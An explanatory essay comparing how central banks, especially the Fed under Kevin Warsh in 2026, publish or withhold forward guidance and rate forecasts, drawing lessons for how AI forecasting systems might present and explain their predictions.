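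Real guidance is often ambiguous. In August 2011 the Fed announced that economic conditions would probably justify very low rates at least until the middle of 2013, which could be either a gloomy forecast or a promise to keep rates low. People seem to have treated much of the Fed's guidance as a forecast. When an announcement led markets to expect higher rates, private forecasters tended to predict lower unemployment, although higher rates should raise it. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, attribute these puzzling responses entirely to Delphic guidance. On this view, forecasters inferred that the Fed had seen good news about the economy. Much of the movement in expected rates on announcement days remains unexplained, so the Fed may also have succeeded in making some promises.

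### What four central banks publish

| Central bank | Forecast of its own rate | Reasons that come with it |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | A single path, since 1997 | A quarterly report and a record of the committee's meeting |
| Norway | A single path, since 2005 | A quarterly report, including a breakdown of what changed the path |
| Sweden | A single path, since 2007 | A report, alternative scenarios, and minutes that name the speakers |
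| United States | One anonymous dot per policymaker, since 2012 | A short statement, a press conference, minutes three weeks later and transcripts after about five years |

Norway's central bank comes closest to explaining the number itself. When it revises its interest rate forecast, it shows how much of the change came from causes such as wages, the exchange rate and interest rates abroad. If its forecast for next year rose by 0.4 percentage points, it might attribute +0.3 to wages, +0.2 to a weaker currency and −0.1 to lower rates abroad. A reader who thinks the bank has misjudged wages then knows roughly how much of the revision to ignore.

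The American chart, the dot plot, explains much less. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that Fed policymakers themselves concede that the chart doesn't show how each person's forecasts for jobs and inflation affect their dot. A dot at 4% could come from someone who expects high inflation, or from someone who expects low inflation but wants to be strict. The two would respond differently to the same news, and nobody outside the Fed can tell which is which.

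All four banks describe their figures as forecasts that depend on how the economy develops, and some of the figures have been badly wrong. In February 2022 Sweden's central bank predicted that it would first raise its rate in the second half of 2024, but it raised it that April. In March 2021 the Fed's median dot showed a rate near zero at the end of 2023, but the actual rate was above 5%. Most other forecasters also missed the surge in inflation, so these errors are weak evidence on whether banks should publish a path, but they show why readers need the assumptions. Someone who knew that the Fed's forecast depended on inflation fading by itself could have discarded the forecast once inflation persisted.

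### When everyone watches the same forecast

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) makes the best-known theoretical argument against central bank openness. In its model, each person picks a number and loses by being far from the truth or from other people's numbers. Bond traders are in roughly this position, because a bond's value to them depends partly on what other traders will pay for it next week. How much matching other people matters is given by *r*, a number between 0 and 1.

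Everyone sees a public forecast, *y*, and each person also has a private estimate, *x*. Their precisions, α and β, are 1 divided by their average squared errors. A person who cared only about the truth would pick the best estimate:

*E* = (α*y* + β*x*)/(α + β)

But the public forecast is also a guide to what other people will pick, because they have all seen it. If everyone else gives it a weight of *w*, a person expects the average pick to be *wy* + (1 − *w*)*E*, and therefore picks

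(1 − *r*)*E* + *r*[*wy* + (1 − *w*)*E*]

Since everyone reasons in the same way, this pick must also give the public forecast a weight of *w*. That is true only if

*w* = α/(α + β(1 − *r*))

When public and private information are equally precise (α = β = 1) and *r* is 0.5, people give the public forecast a weight of 67%, although its accuracy justifies only 50%. Their average squared error is still much lower than if the bank published nothing, at 0.56 compared with 1.00. With the best weight, it would be 0.50.

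Publishing a forecast does harm when the forecast is poor and people care a lot about matching each other. The table uses *r* = 0.75 and a private precision of 1.

| Precision of the public forecast | Weight its accuracy justifies | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | – | – | 1.00 |
| 1/16 | 6% | 20% | 1.28 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/4 | 20% | 50% | 1.25 |
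| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

Lars Svensson, who later became a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, replied in 2006 that the model is really an argument for openness. Making the public forecast slightly more precise does harm only if

α/β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/8, at *r* = 0.75. Improving the public forecast can therefore hurt only if it is no more than one-eighth as precise as private information, and forecasts from central banks with large research departments are unlikely to be that imprecise.

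That factor of eight applies only to improving a forecast the bank already publishes. If the alternative is publishing nothing, publishing does harm whenever α/β is below 2*r* − 1. At *r* = 0.75, that means whenever the public forecast is less than half as precise as private information, a much less extreme condition. But Svensson also showed that a public forecast as precise as private information is always better than none. The model also assumes that society as a whole gains nothing when people match each other. If coordination is useful, as when firms in a supply chain plan for the same level of demand, publishing looks better.

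People in this model know exactly how reliable the public forecast is. They give it extra weight because they expect others to do so, and a rationale describing the forecast's weaknesses wouldn't stop them. Such a rationale would help only readers who had overestimated the forecast's precision.

The model also scores each person separately, so its scores don't show how herding makes the crowd's average less accurate. With equal precisions and *r* = 0.5, publishing lowers the typical person's squared error to 0.56 but raises the squared error of a large crowd's average from almost zero to 0.44.

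This matters to a central bank in particular because it uses market prices to learn what traders know. Morris and Shin examined this problem in a 2005 paper. In the example above, people give their private information a weight of only a third in what they pick. A bank can subtract the effect of its own forecast from the market price, but it must then multiply the remainder by three to recover the private information, which also triples any random noise in the price.

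### Whether markets notice the conditions

Good guidance should make markets react less to economic news, since traders already know roughly what the central bank will do. *Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?* (Ehrmann et al., 2019) tested this across several countries by measuring how much bond yields moved after surprising economic data. It compared guidance tied to economic conditions, guidance tied to a calendar date, and guidance with no stated end.

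Guidance generally reduced traders' reactions to news, but guidance tied to a date in the near future increased them. The proposed explanation, which is close to Morris and Shin's, is that traders learn from market prices as well as from the bank. When the bank publishes a statement, traders rely less on their own research, so prices contain less information. Traders still end up more certain if the statement is informative enough, but one that adds only a little may not make up for the information lost from prices, and traders then react more strongly to the next jobs report.

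A central bank can state its conditions clearly and still mislead people about when they will be met. In August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it wouldn't consider raising its rate until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. Its forecasts suggested that this would take about three years, but unemployment was below 7% by the following spring. The Bank had said it would reconsider its rate at 7%, but hadn't promised to raise it, and didn't do so until November 2017, more than three years after unemployment fell below that level.

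Readers can also anchor on a forecast after its assumptions have failed, even when they have money at stake and read central bank statements for a living. *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, a 2026 Fed paper by Eric Engstrom, found that market and survey expectations move away from the Fed's earlier projections too slowly, which leads to predictable errors. For instance, if the Fed last projected a rate of 3% and later news justifies 4%, the market might move only to 3.6%.

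Including a number in the guidance may matter less than one would think. New Zealand's central bank published an interest-rate forecast with some of its announcements and only a written statement with others. Gerda-Mareike Detmers, Özer Karagedikli and Richhild Moessner compared the two in *Quantitative or Qualitative Forward Guidance* (2018) and found that short- and long-term interest rates reacted very similarly to both. They conclude that communication is important but its exact form is less so. However, New Zealand's traders had seen published forecasts for years, so they could probably infer a forecast from the words alone. Readers of an AI system's reasoning on a topic such as nasal sprays have no similar experience to draw on.

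### The Bank of England and scenarios

After inflation surprised most central banks in 2021 and 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman from 2006 to 2014, to review its forecasting. In April 2024 he reported that the Bank's recent forecasts had been poor, but about as accurate as those of its peers. He criticised its outdated software and recommended dropping its fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as widening bands of colour.

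Bernanke's most relevant criticism was about the central forecast. Unlike the other four banks, the Bank of England did not publish its own rate path. It forecast inflation on the assumption that its rate would follow the path markets expected, so readers had to infer the Bank's own view of rates from the result. If the forecast showed inflation well below the 2% target, for example, the Bank presumably thought markets expected too many rate rises.

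In November 2022, for example, markets expected the Bank to raise its interest rate to about 5.25%, and the Bank forecast that inflation would fall far below its target if it did. The forecast implied that the rate would not need to rise that far, and the Bank also said outright that it would probably peak lower than markets expected. But the rate reached 5.25% the following August, as markets had expected.

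Bernanke recommended that the Bank put less emphasis on the central forecast and regularly publish alternative scenarios, showing what would happen to inflation and interest rates if, say, energy prices rose sharply or workers demanded larger pay rises. He left the decision on whether to publish a rate path for later because he considered it such a consequential change. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios alongside its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. The next month, the European Central Bank published scenarios for a trade war.

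A scenario gives readers part of the bank's reasoning. If energy prices rise, they can look up what the bank expected to follow. But a bank can't cover every possibility, and it may leave out the important ones. Scenarios without probabilities are also harder to score than a forecast, because a bank that publishes enough of them can always point to one that came close.

### The Federal Reserve gives less guidance

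Kevin Warsh became chairman of the Fed in May 2026 and changed its communications at his first meeting. According to ABC News' *A quieter Federal Reserve could mean volatile markets, higher rates* (2026), the statement announcing the June decision had 132 words, down from 341 in April, and gave no hint about future moves. The dot plot had 18 dots instead of 19 because Warsh didn't submit one. He said that submitting a dot was "not helpful in the conduct of policy" (Daly, *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*, 2026). He also announced a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the dot plot.

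Warsh gave his reasons at greater length that August in *In Our Time* (2026), a speech at the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole. He accepts that guidance was essential in the 2008 financial crisis but argues that it does harm in normal times. Policymakers who have signalled a decision in advance feel bound by it, even when the facts change. He thinks guidance in 2021 may have slowed the Fed's response to inflation, and cites the economists Christina and David Romer, who draw a similar lesson from that year.

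Warsh's other main argument is about what he calls a hall of mirrors. The Fed looks to market prices for information about the economy, but if traders mostly watch the Fed, the prices reflect the Fed's own views back at it. He cites Morris and Shin's 2002 paper, whose model supports the concern, although Svensson's reply suggests that silence is the wrong remedy if the Fed's information is good.

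Warsh also declined to publish a reaction function, a rule for how the Fed would change its interest rate in response to data. He argued that economists don't understand the economy well enough for such a rule, and that the important factors change over time. This is a more ambitious claim than his case against signalling decisions. A policymaker who can't write down an exact rule can still say which data would matter most and in which direction.

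Most of the critics focus on that gap. Duncan Weldon, in Clark Center's *Clearer communications* (2026), writes that investors can't simply respond to economic news if they must also guess how the Fed will interpret it. The Fed therefore has to tell investors something before it can learn what it wants to from the bond market. Decker (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Does Not Understand the Federal Reserve*, makes the more basic point that a rate rise reversed the next day would have almost no effect. Today's rate matters mainly for what people think it implies about future rates, so a central bank that hides its intentions gives up much of its influence.

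Adam Posen, who heads the Peterson Institute for International Economics, objects on grounds of accountability. If the Fed decides at the last minute and leaves no consistent record, he told Semafor in *Warsh's hawkish turn meets its skeptics*, "it's very hard to see if you're learning." A rate decision alone doesn't show whether the committee's view of the economy was right. People make much the same argument for publishing an AI system's reasons.

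Warsh has supporters too. Campbell (2026), in *Foreign central banks embrace Warsh's shift to less guidance*, reports that central bankers elsewhere share his wish for more restraint. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues that the dot plot is more trouble than it is worth because the Fed has forecast badly for some time. In the June projections, for example, policymakers' median forecast for inflation at the end of 2026 was 3.6%, up from 2.7% three months earlier, though a war that disrupted oil supplies was largely responsible.

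### How markets have behaved since

| Date in 2026 | What the Fed did | What happened in markets |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Held its rate at 3.50–3.75% and dropped guidance | The two-year Treasury yield rose from 4.05% to 4.16% by the next day |
| 29 July | Held again | Investors sold bonds and long-term rates rose sharply |
| 28 August | Warsh's Jackson Hole speech | The implied chance of a September rise went from 35% to 55% |
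| September | Raised its rate to 3.75–4.00% | Financial conditions tightened |
| 28 October | Held, by 10 votes to 2 | Markets continued to expect a rise in December |

Analysts had predicted larger swings in markets and somewhat higher borrowing costs. One told ABC News that mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher than otherwise. The events fit the first prediction but are weak evidence for it. In June, half of the 18 dots showed at least one rate rise that year, which would have pushed up yields regardless of the statement's length. Oil prices, the war and doubts about whether Warsh would resist President Trump's calls for lower rates also affected the market that summer. Four rate decisions are too few to separate these causes.

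The market reaction to the July meeting is harder to dismiss. Axios' *Fed's Warsh under pressure to clarify message* (2026) describes long-term rates "soaring" afterward. Brooks (2026), in *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?*, argues that the rise in yields forced Warsh to sound tough on inflation in August. If that is right, traders unsure of the Fed's intentions moved prices and the Fed then responded to those prices, so withholding guidance did not stop the Fed and markets from reacting to each other.

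The August speech calmed investors, at least partly because it contained more reasoning. Warsh set out six principles, compared them with current data and concluded that the Fed should focus mainly on prices, but he gave no path for interest rates. Clark Center credits the better reception largely to this attempt to explain how the Fed would react. That would make the speech a small success for publishing reasons without a number, which people rarely propose for AI forecasts. But Warsh also indicated fairly plainly which way rates were going. Analysts at the bank ING thought the speech "smacked of forward guidance", according to Semafor's *Fed chair Warsh’s Jackson Hole speech eases investor fears* (2026).

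*A BACKWARD, LESS FOGGY FED* (Constâncio, 2026) records that market expectations moved by 20 percentage points within two hours of the speech. Investors may have learned a lot from it, or traders may attach more importance to each sentence when a central bank publishes less. Either way, they predicted the next decision. Brooks recalls that "everyone else" also expected the September rise, the first in three years according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high* (2026).

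At the latest meeting, in October, two policymakers wanted to raise rates again immediately. Warsh said that new data would leave the committee "better positioned" to decide in December (Reuters, *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision*, 2026). He also announced that the committee would set rates at seven of its eight meetings in 2027, and probably six in 2028, and use the remaining meetings to discuss strategy (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

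Warsh's colleagues have been less quiet. EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026) reports that, according to the October minutes, some officials who wanted a rise would accept a pause if investors clearly understood that more rises were likely, which amounts to wanting forward guidance. In November, Fed governor Christopher Waller said he was leaning towards a quarter-point rise in December, and that the committee should consider half a point if core inflation for October was around 0.3% or more. An economist at Bank of America counted more commentary from Fed officials in those two weeks than in any comparable period since early 2025, and suggested that Warsh's silence was encouraging it.

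So investors still get guidance, but from individuals who may not represent the committee. The next decision is due on 9 December, and markets expect a rate rise. *Jim Bianco on the Fed's Forward Guidance* (Newman, 2026) reports that the task forces should finish around the end of the year and that any changes would follow in 2027.

### What carries over to AI forecasters

A central bank sets the interest rate it predicts. If the Fed forecasts 4%, it can make the forecast correct by choosing 4%. An AI company that forecasts the Fed's decision can't do this. All its forecasts are Delphic, meaning they predict without committing to anything, so it can't use a forecast to make a promise that stimulates the economy. Much of the economic case for forward guidance therefore doesn't apply to AI forecasts.

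Warsh's fear of being bound by earlier statements mostly doesn't apply to forecasting systems either. A system can move from 20% to 80% overnight, although the change might embarrass its owners. Systems that adjust new forecasts for consistency with old ones, as FutureSearch's does, could have a milder version of the problem. If a new fact makes hundreds of earlier forecasts obsolete, the adjustment could keep the next forecast too close to them. The company can check by running the system with and without the adjustment after major news.

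A bigger concern is that readers are slow to abandon old projections. Professional investors were slow to move away from the Fed's dots, and casual readers will probably be slower. The Fed also replaces its dots every three months, while a public page with an AI forecast can stay online for years. An AI company could rerun its public forecasts regularly, or at least mark those that no longer reflect the news.

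When it does rerun them, it could copy Norway. Suppose the forecast for colds rises from 7% to 12%. If the new version of its system gives 10% on the old evidence, the company could report that three points of the increase came from changes to the system and two from new evidence. This would keep readers from mistaking a software update for news. The split might be different if the company instead ran the old system on the new evidence, and it would need enough runs to average out the noise. But the method takes little extra work, and it explains the change in the forecast without relying on a model's account of its own reasoning.

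The complaints about Warsh suggest that people who follow a forecast closely want to know how it will respond to news. Waller's statement about December did this in a sentence. An AI forecaster could do the same with probabilities, as in this invented forecast of the Fed's decision:

| If core inflation for the month is | Chance of a rate rise |
|---|---|
| 0.3% or more | 95% |
| Below 0.3% | 70% |
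| Not yet known | 85% |

A reader can update the forecast as soon as the data come out. The reader can also calculate from the three figures that the forecaster puts the chance of high inflation at 60%, because (85 − 70)/(95 − 70) = 0.6. Someone who disagrees with that probability can substitute their own and recalculate the overall forecast. The Fed can't easily produce such a table, because its 19 policymakers would have to agree on it. An AI system can, though its answers to conditional questions may be less reliable than its ordinary forecasts.

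Circularity between forecasts and market prices may be a worse problem for AI forecasters than for central banks. Many AI systems use market prices to make their forecasts, and traders increasingly read those forecasts before they trade. A central bank at least has confidential data from the banks it supervises, whereas an AI system relies mostly on public information. A company could publish one forecast made with market prices and one made without them. The second would often be less accurate, as Bridgewater's was on heavily traded markets, but traders could use it to see whether the system had found anything that wasn't already reflected in prices.

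Morris and Shin's model gives little reason to withhold an AI forecast on short-range questions. The best systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters, so their forecasts are usually more precise than a reader's own information. In the model, publishing such forecasts is better than silence, however much people want to match each other's actions. Publishing is riskier on questions such as when AI will surpass humans at most work. Nobody knows how precise those forecasts are, and investors and governments watch each other closely, so a poor forecast could have a lot of influence simply because everyone expects everyone else to use it.
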